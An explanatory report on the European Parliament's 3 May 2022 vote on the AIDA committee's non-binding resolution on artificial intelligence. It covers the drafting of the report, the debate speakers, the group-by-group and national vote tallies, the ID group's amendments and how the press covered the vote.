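# The European Parliament's vote of 3 May 2022 on the AIDA report on artificial intelligence

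## What was Parliament asked to adopt?

On 3 May 2022 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on artificial intelligence by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions. The resolution was the final product of the temporary Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA). It set out what members wanted the European Union to do about AI by 2030 but did not change any law.

The European Parliament is the EU's directly elected chamber. It cannot normally propose laws itself. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes them, and Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, amend them and decide whether to adopt them. Most of Parliament's detailed work happens in standing committees for subjects such as industry, civil liberties or employment. AI falls under several of these, and in the summer of 2020 Parliament set up a separate committee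 for it.

The European Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence* (2020) passed on 17 June by 574 votes to 41, with 72 abstentions. It gave AIDA 33 members and a twelve-month term to analyse how AI would affect the EU economy, from skills and health to defence, investigate the difficulties of deploying it, and study the strategies of countries outside the EU. At the end of its term, the committee had to give the standing committees an evaluation with common objectives and a roadmap for meeting them. Its tasks did not include drafting legislation. AIDA began work in September 2020, according to *AIDA Adopts Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (Pingen, 2022), and its term ended on 23 March 2022, about half a year later than originally planned.

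Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, chaired the committee. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, was its rapporteur, the member who drafts a report and steers it through committee and then through the plenary, the sitting of all members. Members sit in cross-national political groups, of which there were seven in May 2022:

- EPP (European People's Party): Christian democrats and other centre-right parties, the largest group and Voss's own.
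- S&D (Socialists and Democrats): social democrats.
- Renew Europe: liberals and centrists, including Tudorache.
- Greens/EFA: green parties together with regionalists.
- ID (Identity and Democracy): nationalist and far-right parties, among them France's Rassemblement National and Italy's Lega.
- ECR (European Conservatives and Reformists): national conservatives, with Poland's Law and Justice as the biggest party.
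- The Left: left-wing socialists and communists.

Some members belong to no group and sit as non-attached.

### From Voss's draft to the committee vote

Voss's first version differed a good deal from the text that reached the plenary. In the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021), dated 2 November, he was alarmed about Europe and relaxed about the technology. The global tech race had become "a fight for survival for the EU", and without swift action the Union would end up "a digital colony of China, the US and other states". The vast majority of AI systems, on the other hand, carried almost no risk or none at all, and only a very small number of uses needed regulation. The draft also compared AI to a fifth element after air, earth, water and fire, and put its expected contribution to the world economy by 2030 at 11 billion euros, supposedly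 close to China's entire GDP. (The final text has 11 trillion.)

Members tabled 1,384 amendments by the deadline of 16 December 2021. The last batch, the European Parliament's *Ändringsförslag 1109* (2021) in its Swedish version, shows how members disagreed over a proposed AI research centre. Voss had proposed a leading centre with about a billion euros a year for ten years. He and his EPP colleagues now also wanted to concentrate European resources in a single region. Damian Boeselager, for the Greens/EFA, wanted to delete the paragraph on the centre. Henna Virkkunen, from Voss's group, and several S&D members proposed nearly identical wording for a distributed centre built on regional ones. The final text follows the distributed model and calls for several "AI lighthouses". It keeps Voss's hope that they will draw talent and private money to Europe but drops the billion euros a year.

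Members were similarly split over regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI systems before putting them on the market. Members of The Left warned that industry lobbyists would use sandboxes to bring in high-risk AI. Renew members, including Tudorache, wanted companies to be able to experiment in an unregulated space. The final text supports sandboxes, but under the supervision of the competent authorities.

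In a committee debate on 13 January 2022, the political groups differed over how a future AI law should fit with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, while Boeselager stressed the need to fight discrimination, as reported in Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Damian Boeselager insists on need to fight against discrimination*. By the second debate, on 10 February, only the first chapter and parts of the second were finished. Mangin, in *Artificial intelligence, last sticking points of Axel Voss' report debated*, quotes Voss complaining that the same issues kept coming back: data protection, geopolitics, and whether to mention China by name. Job security, the Green Deal (the EU's climate programme) and the future of democracy were also unresolved. Brando Benifei (S&D) said a lot of work remained. Andrus Ansip (Renew) wanted to leave law enforcement out,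 Geert Bourgeois (ECR) warned against burdening small companies, and Pernando Barrena Arza (The Left) said safeguards for democracy were missing.

Most of the compromises toned down the alarm about Europe's decline and gave more attention to harm. The European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022), the text that AIDA sent to the plenary, no longer mentions a digital colony and warns only that the EU risks "having to follow rules and standards set by others". It describes most AI systems as "low-risk" instead of nearly risk-free. The committee kept Voss's remark that many fears about AI rest on hypothetical ideas such as superintelligence, but added that AI systems were already discriminating by race and sex and that legislators had to deal with it. Voss had named authoritarian states as the manipulators of digital tools, and the final text adds "some corporate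 actors". It also names China throughout and has a separate section on law enforcement, so Ansip lost that argument.

AIDA voted on the report on 22 March 2022, the day before its term ran out. The European Parliament's *Procès-verbal de la réunion du mardi 22 mars 2022* (2022), the minutes of the meeting, records that all the compromise amendments passed in the morning and that the individual amendments they covered lapsed. In the afternoon the committee adopted the report by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. Those in favour were nine members from the EPP, six from S&D, five from Renew, three from the Greens/EFA and two non-attached members. Both votes against came from The Left, cast by Barrena Arza and Sandra Pereira. Three ECR and three ID members abstained, so no group split its vote. The minutes give no reasons for anyone's vote, though Barrena Arza's complaint in February suggests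 why he voted against.

Agence Europe's *Roadmap for artificial intelligence, Axel Voss' report adopted in European Parliament committee* correctly reports the result of the committee vote but wrongly says the report prefers a European AI Board to an expensive new agency. That preference was in paragraph 104 of Voss's draft, which the European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021) reproduces next to a rewrite proposed by the S&D group. The committee's final text contains only a general call for consistent coordination and enforcement across the EU.

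### Legal effect and majority

The AIDA report was an own-initiative report, which Parliament draws up without a legislative proposal before it. Such a report is not binding, but it can state a position, make requests of the Commission and the member states, and give members wording to reuse when a bill arrives. Voss later used the same kind of report for copyright and generative AI, and Brussels Signal's *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP's report on AI and copyright* (2026) describes the outcome as a non-binding resolution that calls on the Commission to act.

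Parliament has a stronger tool under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets a majority of all its members formally ask the Commission for a legislative proposal. The Commission must give reasons if it declines. Parliament did this in October 2020 with resolutions on AI ethics and liability. The AIDA report made no such request. It ends with an instruction to forward the resolution to the Council and the Commission. In paragraph 120, Parliament acknowledges that the EU lacks the power to legislate on everything in the roadmap, and recommends high-level political talks with the member states instead.

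A text of this kind needs only a simple majority. *Article 231* of the same treaty lets Parliament act by a majority of the votes cast unless the treaties provide otherwise. Under paragraph 3 of the European Parliament's *Rule 187* (2019), only votes for and against count, in committee as well as in plenary. (The current Rules of Procedure have the same wording, in the European Parliament's *Rule 194*.) With 34 votes against, 35 in favour would have carried the resolution, however many members abstained. Each member's choice is on record because a change to the rules, the European Parliament's *EP Rules of Procedure, Rules 166 and 195(3)* (2014), requires a roll-call vote, recorded by name, whenever a committee or the plenary takes its final vote on a report.

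### The AI Act was a different file

The resolution was separate from the AI Act, the EU regulation on artificial intelligence. The Commission had proposed that law in April 2021, with binding duties for companies and public bodies. It was still in committee, and Parliament had not yet voted on it, when Parliament voted on the AIDA report on 3 May 2022. Parltrack, a website that collects Parliament's files, lists amendments to the AI Act from the Legal Affairs Committee dated 24 March 2022, two days after AIDA's last vote. The resolution and the Act are easy to confuse, partly because the Act's two co-rapporteurs, Tudorache and Benifei, had both sat on AIDA and voted for its report. Their draft on the AI Act, dated 20 April, appeared online as *European Parliament PR of 20 april 2022* under a headline that wrongly announced that Parliament had adopted its position.

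### The content of the resolution

The committee's text has 304 numbered paragraphs and is the source of the details and paragraph numbers below. Its opening paragraphs reappear in the adopted version, which the Official Journal printed in December 2022, for instance in Polish as the European Parliament's *Sztuczna inteligencja w epoce cyfrowej* (2022). The European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022) summarizes the adopted text and covers the same main recommendations.

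The report's premise is that the EU has fallen behind the United States and China. Only eight of the top 200 digital companies are based in the EU, and in 2020 only 7% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI. The US and China account for more than 80% of the 25 billion euros that investors put into AI and blockchain companies each year, and the EU accounts for 7%. Members conclude that the US leads overall, that China is catching up quickly, and that the EU is ahead on regulation. Some of the figures are less reliable than they look. Paragraph 112 compares public investment of 1 billion euros a year in the EU with 5.1 billion in the US and up to 6.8 billion in China, but the European figure dates from 2018, and the same paragraph puts EU investment in AI in 2019 at between 7.9 and 9 billion.

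Parliament was asked to adopt a "roadmap" to 2030, with chapters on regulation, the single market, infrastructure, research and skills, public trust, industry and security. In it, members ask the Commission to propose new digital laws only as regulations, which apply directly in every member state, and not as directives. Each country has to write a directive into its own national law, which could produce 27 different versions.

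The AIDA report calls for rules whose strictness depends on the risk of a particular use, not on the technology as such. High-risk uses need strict safeguards, while for low-risk ones a duty to be transparent towards users may often be enough. Whether a use is high-risk depends on its context and on the probability, severity and possible irreversibility of the harm (paragraphs 133 and 134). Paragraph 15 describes AI as able to solve only clearly defined tasks in niches such as chess or image recognition, a description that became outdated when ChatGPT was released later that year.

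Much of the roadmap concerns funding and digital skills. Members ask for more than the 7.6 billion euros in the Digital Europe programme, the EU's fund for digital technology. They also call on the member states to keep their promise to spend 3% of GDP on research, up from 2.32% in 2020. The EU had 7.8 million information technology specialists in 2019 and the Commission wanted 20 million, so members want digital skills to be part of basic education from primary school on.

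Members criticise surveillance in strong terms but do not call for a ban on facial recognition in public places. They warn that AI makes mass surveillance possible, reject the scoring of citizens by public authorities as contrary to European values, and condemn EU companies that sell authoritarian governments biometric systems that would be illegal to use in the EU. They also say that covert AI monitoring of workers should not be allowed, and that public research money should not fund mass surveillance or social scoring.

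The text calls for a ban on autonomous weapons. Paragraph 53 recalls Parliament's earlier calls for an international ban on lethal weapons that work without meaningful human control. Paragraph 292 asks the Council for a joint position and insists on negotiations towards a binding treaty against fully autonomous weapons, under which a human would always decide whom or what to attack.

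## What did Voss, Tudorache, the Commission and the groups say?

The plenary debated the AIDA report on the morning of 3 May 2022 and voted on it that afternoon. Most of the quotations from that day come from written press statements on a single page of IEU Monitoring (2022), a website that reprints EU press releases. Renew wrote its statement before the vote, since it calls the report "set to be adopted", and the S&D wrote its statement afterwards. Parliament also published its own release after the vote; the Lithuanian version, the European Parliament's *Europos Parlamentas siūlo ES nustatyti pasaulinius dirbtinio intelekto standartus* (2022), is timestamped 16:14. News coverage reports only one quotation, from Voss, as spoken in the chamber.

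### The order of the debate

The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2022) list the speakers at the sitting but not what they said. Voss introduced the report. Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for digital policy, answered him. One speaker for each group followed, in this order: Eva Maydell (EPP), Brando Benifei (S&D), Andrus Ansip (Renew), Damian Boeselager (Greens/EFA), Alessandra Basso (ID), Kosma Złotowski (ECR) and Pernando Barrena Arza (The Left).

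Another 19 members then spoke. Tudorache was third, although he had chaired the committee. Five more spoke under the "catch-the-eye" procedure, which gives short slots at the end of a debate to members who are not on the speakers' list. Two of them, Clare Daly and Sandra Pereira, belonged to The Left. Vestager and Voss spoke again to close the debate, which ended at 11.16.

Thirty-two members spoke, including Voss: ten from the EPP, seven from the S&D, four from Renew, three each from the Greens/EFA and The Left, two each from ID and ECR, and one non-attached member. About two thirds of the speakers came from the three largest groups, all of which had backed the report in committee.

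The vote was the last of the afternoon's voting session. Members may explain their votes orally afterwards, and the contents list of the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2022) shows that they did so on five other reports that day, but nobody did on the AIDA report.

### Voss: standards, colonies and a fragmented market

Voss told the chamber that the EU had "the opportunity to set global standards", according to Science|Business' *Parliament gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022). He said that if Europeans lost their leadership position, they would resign themselves to being "digital colonies subjugated to other regions that don't share our values".

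In his speech, Voss brought back the phrase "digital colony", which the committee had removed from his draft. He also writes on his website that Europe must not become a digital colony. The draft had named both China and the United States as possible colonisers, but in the chamber he spoke only of regions with different values, which fits China better than the US.

Voss's remark about losing a leadership position makes sense only for regulation, the one area where the report he was presenting puts the EU ahead. Otherwise, the report says that the EU has fallen behind. In his written statement for Parliament's press release, Voss said that the roadmap puts the EU "in a position to take a global leadership role", which implies that it did not yet have that role.

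The resolution links falling behind to losing control more clearly. According to the European Parliament's summary, if Europe falls behind, undemocratic actors might often set future technical standards, harming Europe's political stability and competitiveness.

Outside the debate, Voss told Science|Business that market fragmentation was the "number one barrier" holding the EU back. Without a truly harmonised digital market, he argued, investment and data do not cross borders, which prevents "innovation of any kind". This last claim is too strong, since the same article reports current public and private investment of 14 billion euros, with a target of 20 billion by the end of the decade. But his view of fragmentation fits the report's request for regulations instead of directives.

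For research, Voss recommended AI lighthouses "or even lighthouse regions", where companies and researchers from several countries could pool resources and test products outside the fragmented rules. The committee had chosen a distributed network over a single centre, but Voss evidently still liked the idea of regions with special conditions.

In a written statement in German, which IEU Monitoring reprints, he added that the EU had to leave room for innovation by speeding up its lawmaking and improving access to data. He also wanted fast connections, and digital training that would help keep AI specialists in Europe. In his English statement in Parliament's release, he mentioned neither faster lawmaking nor data access, and called for "maximum investment" instead.

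While the report was going through Parliament, Voss had already said in a Facebook interview, covered by EU Reporter's *AI*, that the rules had to come fast and be flexible. He does not name a stage of the legislative process that Parliament or the Council could shorten, either in that interview or in the German statement.

### Vestager's answer for the Commission

Vestager spoke twice in the debate. Science|Business quotes her on a network of AI excellence centres that the Commission was already building, but does not say whether she made the remark in the chamber. She said the network was meant "to bring together excellence, because we know that talent attracts talent", and that the EU would have to invest if it wanted the best people to come.

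Vestager in effect agreed with Parliament on two general points, the pooling of research and the need for money, but offered less than it had asked for on both. The report calls on the Commission to set up AI lighthouses within Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Vestager described a network already under way, but did not say whether it would count as a lighthouse or whether the Commission would create others. She gave no figure for the investment.

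Parliament wanted AI data centres and testing sites, simpler grant applications, more consistent reviews of research proposals, and more university teaching posts in AI with adequate salaries. The article includes no reply from Vestager to these more specific requests or to Voss's complaint about fragmentation. It quotes her only once, though, so she may have addressed them in the debate.

### Tudorache: AI as geopolitics

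Tudorache agreed with Voss that Europe should help write the world's rules for AI, but he emphasized alliances more. In a statement published by Renew Europe (2022) after the committee vote in March, he had named cooperation with "like-minded democratic partners" as a key lesson of the report.

He made the argument at greater length in two written statements on 3 May. In Parliament's release, he said that Europe's future competitiveness in the digital sector depended on the rules it set now, and that those rules had to match its values, including democracy, fundamental rights and respect for the international order. He said this was urgent because the struggle between authoritarianism and democracy was becoming more acute and "more deadly", as Russia's invasion of Ukraine had shown.

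In Renew's release, Tudorache called AI "geopolitical" and said he was happy that the committee "did not shy away from taking geopolitical sides". The committee had argued over whether to name China.

That day, members also debated cyber-attacks following the invasion of Ukraine and the war's effects on transport and tourism. Tudorache cited the war as evidence of a wider conflict between political systems, but he did not claim that AI had played a part in the invasion. His argument supports closer cooperation among democracies. It does not settle how strict their common rules should be, and the groups that supported the report disagreed on that.

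### Where the supporters disagreed

In *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2022), published the day after the vote, the EPP Group called for clear standards for a human-centred approach and for harmonised, flexible and risk-based regulation. The group also published its own conclusions on AIDA, with a foreword by its chairman, Manfred Weber, and a joint contribution by Maydell and Voss. According to Agriland, Deirdre Clune, an Irish EPP member who spoke in the debate, said in a radio interview that AI could help farmers decide which crops to grow and how much fertiliser to use, and so serve the EU's climate goals.

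Renew's written statement concentrated on investment and small firms. Ansip, who had negotiated the report for the group, wanted the EU to use more AI and to increase its investment significantly so that it would have competitive products. He also said that AI should respect people's privacy. Renew highlighted the report's proposals to create an EU cyber defence agency and to spare start-ups and small companies unnecessary paperwork. The ALDE Party, a European liberal party whose members sit in Renew, repeated Ansip's statement the next day in *European Parliament endorses roadmap for EU leadership on AI* (2022).

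Svenja Hahn, Renew's coordinator on AIDA, wanted the upcoming AI Act to adopt the report's main points, supporting innovation and small companies while guaranteeing civil rights and consumer protection.

The S&D welcomed the benefits of AI for health care, the environment and small companies, but its statement is mostly about surveillance. Benifei wrote that the group wanted to avoid "at any price" turning Europe into a surveillance society. He said the S&D would keep fighting to ban the surveillance of workers and the use of biometric recognition in public spaces, which identifies people by their faces or other bodily features, because both were against European values. Ibán García del Blanco, the group's spokesperson on AIDA, wrote that AI-powered surveillance at work should not be allowed because it severely compromises fundamental rights and mental health.

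Both demands go further than the text the S&D supported. The report opposes covert AI monitoring of workers, while García del Blanco also objected to open monitoring. The report also does not call for a ban on facial recognition in public places. García del Blanco nevertheless called it "very balanced" and praised it for covering the Green Deal, democracy and gender balance.

Data was another likely point of conflict. Voss wanted better access to it, while Benifei wanted no weakening of Europe's protection of privacy and personal data. Both aims can be met with data about machines or the weather, for example, but this is much harder with data about people. The committee had already argued over the GDPR, and neither statement includes a way to resolve the question.

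The AI Act's two co-rapporteurs also had different priorities. On 3 May Benifei wrote mainly about surveillance inside Europe and Tudorache about authoritarian states outside it.

### The Greens/EFA, ID, ECR and The Left

The coverage does not report what the other four groups argued that morning. Science|Business and IEU Monitoring quote nobody from them. Mangin's *European Parliament sets out a roadmap to 2030* comes closest, mentioning that several members in the debate voiced concern about surveillance and facial recognition in public spaces. It does not name them, so they may have been critics of the report or supporters such as Benifei. Only the transcript of the debate, item 3 in the European Parliament's verbatim report, would show who said what.

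What these groups had said in committee is better documented, but it concerned earlier versions of the text.

Boeselager, Alexandra Geese and Kim van Sparrentak spoke for the Greens/EFA. In committee, Boeselager's main concern had been discrimination.

Basso and Gilles Lebreton spoke for ID. The press statements and news reports contain no argument from either of them for or against the report.

The ECR speakers were Złotowski and Assita Kanko. In committee, their colleague Geert Bourgeois had raised a worry about small companies. Renew shared that worry and still voted for the report in the committee vote, so the worry alone does not explain why the ECR abstained.

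The Left's three speakers were Barrena Arza, Daly and Pereira. Barrena Arza and Pereira were the two members who had opposed the report in committee. Barrena Arza had also signed the group's first amendment, in the European Parliament's *Amendements 1* (2021), which added Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to the treaty articles the text cites. Article 16 guarantees the protection of personal data. The amendment shows that privacy mattered to the group, but not whether any of the three raised it on 3 May.

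## How did the political groups vote?

Of Parliament's 705 members, 495 voted in favour, 34 voted against, 102 abstained and 74 did not vote. The table uses the European Parliament's roll-call results, which HowTheyVote.eu sorted by group and country.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 155 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| S&D | 132 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Renew | 95 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
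| Greens/EFA | 63 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| ID | 22 | 2 | 34 | 7 |
| ECR | 3 | 0 | 51 | 10 |
| The Left | 0 | 26 | 8 | 5 |
| Non-attached | 25 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 495 | 34 | 102 | 74 |

The EPP, S&D, Renew and Greens/EFA supplied 445 of the 495 votes in favour. Of the 449 members of these groups who voted, one voted against and three abstained. (The four groups also happen to have 495 members in total. That is a coincidence, since 46 of them did not vote and 50 votes in favour came from elsewhere.)

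Support was much weaker among the other 182 members who voted, and most of those who did not vote in favour abstained. Most of the nationalist and conservative right abstained, with ECR and ID accounting for 85 of the 102 abstentions but only two votes against. The Left cast 26 of the 34 votes against and none in favour.

The abstainers could not have changed the result. The EPP, S&D and Renew together cast 382 votes in favour, enough to pass the resolution even if everyone else who took part had voted against it.

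### Three ways to measure the support

The 495 votes in favour are 78% of the members voting, 94% of the votes for and against, and 70% of all members.

The 94% is the legally relevant share, because abstentions do not count towards the majority, but it overstates the resolution's popularity by leaving out the roughly one in six voters who abstained. The 70% understates it by counting absent members as if they had withheld their support. The attendance register in the European Parliament's minutes lists 15 members as excused that day, including Geert Bourgeois, who had abstained for the ECR in committee. The EPP had the most members missing from the vote, 22, and there is little reason to think that they disagreed with their unanimous colleagues. The 78% is probably the best measure of opinion in the chamber, because it covers everyone who voted, including those who abstained.

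A formal request for legislation under Article 225 would have needed the votes of a majority of all members, which was 353 at the time. The AIDA report easily exceeded that number, but some members may have found it easier to support because it was not binding.

### What changed since the committee vote

The plenary result was very similar to the AIDA committee's vote six weeks earlier. In committee, 76% voted in favour, 6% voted against and 18% abstained, calculated from the European Parliament's minutes. In plenary, the shares were 78%, 5% and 16%.

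Some groups were less united in plenary than in committee, however, and only the EPP was unanimous. All three ID members of the committee had abstained in March, but 22 of the group's 58 voters supported the resolution in May. Both members of The Left had voted against in committee, but eight of the group's 34 voters abstained in plenary. The ECR's position hardly changed, with 51 abstentions and three votes in favour.

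The single vote against from Renew and the single abstention from the S&D may reflect disagreement or voting mistakes. Members can report such mistakes afterwards, and Parliament updates its list of corrections for two weeks after the session, then publishes it in the Official Journal. The corrections are for information only and do not change the result of 495 votes to 34.

### National delegations and the split in ID

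The country totals are useful mainly because they show which parties within a group behaved differently. HowTheyVote.eu gives these figures for ten countries:

| Country | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 78 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| France | 60 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Italy | 39 | 1 | 29 | 7 |
| Spain | 47 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Poland | 22 | 0 | 22 | 8 |
| Romania | 25 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
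| Netherlands | 21 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Belgium | 14 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Czechia | 11 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Hungary | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Italian and Polish MEPs cast half of the abstentions, 51 of 102. Both countries had large delegations in the groups that mostly abstained. Italy had Lega in ID and Fratelli d'Italia in the ECR, and Poland had Law and Justice in the ECR.

These totals do not show how each party voted. But Parliament also held secret ballots that afternoon on nominations to the EU's Court of Auditors, and the minutes list the members who took part by group. The first list gives a good idea of who was present. It includes 56 ID members, compared with the 58 who voted on the AI report. If mostly the same people voted both times, the list can be used to estimate how ID split.

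Twenty-two Italians from ID and seven from the ECR took part in the ballot, and the same total, 29 Italians, abstained on AI. The match may be partly coincidence, because a few members came and went during the session, but it strongly suggests that nearly all of Lega abstained. HowTheyVote.eu lists one Lega member, Matteo Adinolfi, as abstaining.

In France, by contrast, only eight members across all groups abstained or voted against. Four French members of The Left took part in the ballot, and nobody from The Left voted for the resolution. If those four were still present for that vote, at most four French ID members abstained or voted against. Fourteen French ID members took part in the ballot, so at least ten probably voted in favour. They belonged to the Rassemblement National or sat with its delegation.

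The split extended beyond the French and Italian members. Nine Germans abstained or voted against. If they included the five German members of The Left who took part in the ballot, at most four were from the Alternative für Deutschland, the German party in ID. That party had seven members in the ballot, so at least three of them probably supported the resolution too. Belgium's ID members appear to have abstained, since the country's five abstentions match its three ID members and two ECR members in the ballot.

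The figures don't show why ID's parties diverged. Jordan Bardella of France and Christine Anderson of Germany, who represented the group in the committee vote, both abstained, so their parties seem to have become more favourable to the report by May.

The same method explains the votes of Poland, the other divided delegation, and Hungary, one of the united ones. Twenty-two Polish ECR members took part in the ballot and 22 Poles abstained on AI, so Poland's even split was almost certainly between Law and Justice and its allies on one side and the Polish opposition on the other. All 19 Hungarians who voted were in favour. About 12 of them were non-attached, mostly from Fidesz, which was the governing party at the time and had left the EPP in 2021. Hungarians therefore cast nearly half of the 25 non-attached votes in favour.

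### ID's seven amendments

The European Parliament's plenary version of the committee's text is dated 5 April. On 27 April, six days before the vote, Bardella, Anderson and Basso (2022) tabled seven amendments to it for the ID group, numbered 5 to 11. These would have added one paragraph and changed six others.

Two of the amendments concerned sovereignty fairly directly. Amendment 5 would have added a paragraph 51a describing AI-driven mass surveillance, both civil and military, as a threat to fundamental rights and an opening for unlawful interference in national sovereignty. The report already warned about mass surveillance, so the new element was national sovereignty. Amendment 10 would have deleted "borderless" from a list of qualities that AI-based public services should have. ID kept the demands that these services be interoperable, personalised and user-friendly. Services can hardly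 be interoperable between countries without crossing borders in some sense, so the deletion was mostly symbolic.

Amendment 9 also used the language of sovereignty, but at the European level, which was surprising for a nationalist group like ID. The committee wanted a common European data space, where companies and public bodies can share data across the EU, and linked it to the EU's "open strategic autonomy". ID preferred a competitive and secure European infrastructure for managing data, and the phrase "strategic sovereignty". The amendment kept the passages supporting sector-specific data spaces, common standards and interoperable cloud services.

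In amendment 7, ID wanted access to non-personal data to be "justified". It also wanted to replace the committee's remark that most of the non-personal data generated in the EU had gone unused. Bardella and colleagues proposed instead that the EU give guidance on ethical research and design, and ensure the integrity of data and individual access and control. Individual control is an odd thing to mention in a paragraph about non-personal data, such as machine readings, because there is often no individual to exercise it.

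Two amendments concerned online content. Paragraph 55 deals with AI-driven malware, identity theft and deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos or recordings. Amendment 6 would have added the principle that what is illegal offline is also illegal online. Most other groups could presumably have accepted this. Paragraph 94 says that AI could help limit fake news and hate speech but has performed badly at understanding context, and it already requires full respect for freedom of expression. Amendment 8 went further, stating that automated filtering must never restrict or obstruct freedom of expression and information. Taken literally, this would rule out almost any filter, since even a good one sometimes removes lawful posts.

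Amendment 11, on military AI, was the most substantial. The committee had said only that military and national security uses should be treated completely differently from civilian ones. ID wanted temporary legal frameworks for them that would not limit in advance the EU's capacity to develop and deploy AI. It also called for worldwide talks on a control system for AI weapons, and for updates to the existing treaties on arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation. These demands conflict, because an effective control system would limit what the EU could develop. The amendment did not change paragraph 292, which calls for a binding treaty against fully autonomous weapons.

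None of the seven amendments challenged the report's main recommendations on risk-based rules, investment or EU-wide regulations, so they are a poor explanation for ID's 34 abstentions. They do not explain the split either, since a member of Lega and a member of the Rassemblement National both signed them.

### Votes on parts of the text

Before the final vote, groups can ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph, or for a split vote, in which members vote separately on parts of a passage. HowTheyVote.eu notes that there were roll-call votes on amendments to the AIDA report. The minutes of the sitting give only the final outcome and refer to an annex for amendments, separate votes and split votes. ID had 65 members, so its proposals needed many votes from other groups to pass. The final tally and the group's abstentions don't show whether the proposals got those votes.

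*54 Written explanations of Patrick BREYER* includes an explanation of vote on behalf of the European Pirates, a small delegation in the Greens/EFA group that campaigns for digital rights. Breyer regrets that initiatives to ban facial recognition for law enforcement, and to soften the passages on strengthening intellectual property law, "did not go through" despite the Pirates' support. Amendments 1 to 4 may have contained these proposals, but Breyer does not give amendment numbers or sponsors, or say whether the proposals failed in committee or in plenary.

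A ban on facial recognition would have been hard to pass because of the sizes of the groups. The S&D, Greens/EFA and The Left had 232 members voting on 3 May. If all 631 voting members had voted for or against, a majority would have been 316, so the three groups would have needed 84 more votes even with all their own members in favour. The ban would have failed without nearly all of Renew's 96 voting members or some votes from the right.

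### What the written explanation reveals about motives

Breyer's statement is mostly favourable. He welcomes the calls for legislation on AI at work, the promotion of digital literacy, and the safeguards for health data. He also thinks AI will be crucial for the green transition. His main warning concerns paragraph 94, which ID wanted to change in amendment 8. He argues that content filters must be barred because AI understands context poorly, so they remove too much and damage freedom of speech. In his view, AI may detect and flag patterns, but a human should decide when free speech is at stake. The Pirates and ID had a similar worry about this paragraph, although ID and the Pirates' group voted differently.

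Breyer does not say how he voted, but he probably voted in favour. Nobody in the Greens/EFA voted against, and in many of his other explanations he says that he abstained or opposed a text, which he does not do here. In October 2020 the Pirates refused to support Parliament's report on AI ethics because it did not clearly reject biometric surveillance in public places. Breyer raised a similar objection to the AIDA report, but only as a regret at the end of his explanation.

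He described a similar conflict when explaining a vote on Moldova. The Pirates disliked a paragraph that praised a temporary ban on disinformation websites, but they could not vote on it separately, so they weighed the text as a whole and voted for it. Many of the 495 votes for the AIDA report may have involved a similar compromise, especially in the S&D, whose negotiators wanted stricter limits on surveillance than the text contained.

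The figures do not show why the 51 ECR members abstained, or why eight members of The Left abstained while 26 voted against. An abstention can mean that a member supports only part of a text, objects to one paragraph or is following the group's recommendation.

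## How was the vote reported, and did it shape the AI Act?

Much of the reporting drew on the press release that Parliament issued on the afternoon of the vote. The English version, which IEU Monitoring reprints, starts with three points: an EU roadmap to 2030; the benefits of AI for climate change, pandemics and the labour market; and a warning about fundamental rights, particularly privacy. The release gave the full result but not which groups had opposed the text or abstained. It also left out that the text was not binding, which readers had to infer from the word "recommendations".

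The release after the committee vote in March had a fourth point, preserved in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial intelligence*, that an imbalance in favour of dominant tech platforms was a systemic risk to democracy. The May release mentioned the platforms lower down, in the second half of a sentence about authoritarian regimes.

The European Parliament's press release also differed between languages. The Lithuanian version is shorter than the English one and has neither Tudorache's statement nor any mention of the AI Act, so a journalist who relied on it would not have learned that a binding law was on its way. But it includes members' concern about weapons that work without meaningful human control, which the English version leaves out.

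### What the press led with

The resolution was long, and most outlets picked the part that suited their readers. Mangin's report in Agence Europe, a news service on EU affairs, led with the plan to close the EU's AI gap. The next day, EUobserver's *EU falling behind in global AI race, MEPs warn* (2022) took up the same theme in its headline and opened with the geopolitical risks of lagging behind the US and China. Science|Business, which covers research policy, led on 5 May with research and Voss's warning about digital colonies.

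*EU Parliament Wants the EU to Be an AI Global Standard-Setter*, from the business news site PYMNTS, stressed cooperation with the United States. It also took the release's phrase "non-democratic actors" as a clear reference to China. The release does not name any country there, but the guess is reasonable because the resolution names China throughout.

The specialist accounts covered narrower subjects. The law firm Pinsent Masons wrote about liability, consumer protection and intellectual property, where the resolution could eventually affect its clients. VPH Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age report adopted in Plenary* (2022) covered health care. On 20 June, Pingen (2022) led with surveillance in *MEPs Warn against Mass Surveillance through AI*, which appeared in eucrim, a publication on European criminal law. She clearly used more than the release, because she also reports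 the objection to AI that spies on citizens in policing, border control and the courts.

Romania's Curierul Naţional printed the European Parliament's press release, labelled as such, and the French AI news site ActuIA published a slightly rearranged version. Digital Watch's *European Parliament* is a short, neutral summary.

| Account | Result of the vote | Mentions the AI Act | Makes clear that the text is not law |
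|---|---|---|---|
| Mangin (Agence Europe) | Full | No | No |
| Science|Business | None | Yes | No |
| PYMNTS | Without abstentions | Yes | Yes |
| ActuIA | Full | Yes | No |
| Curierul Naţional | Full | Yes | No |
| Pinsent Masons | None | Yes | Yes |
| VPH Institute | None | Yes | Yes |
| Digital Watch | None | No | No |
| Pingen (eucrim) | None | No | No |

None of these nine accounts explains why anyone voted against or abstained. PYMNTS gave only "495 votes to 34", leaving out the abstentions, which made the resolution look more popular than it was. Pinsent Masons was clearest about the legal position, writing that the vote had "no practical legal effect" but showed that members were willing to support reforms.

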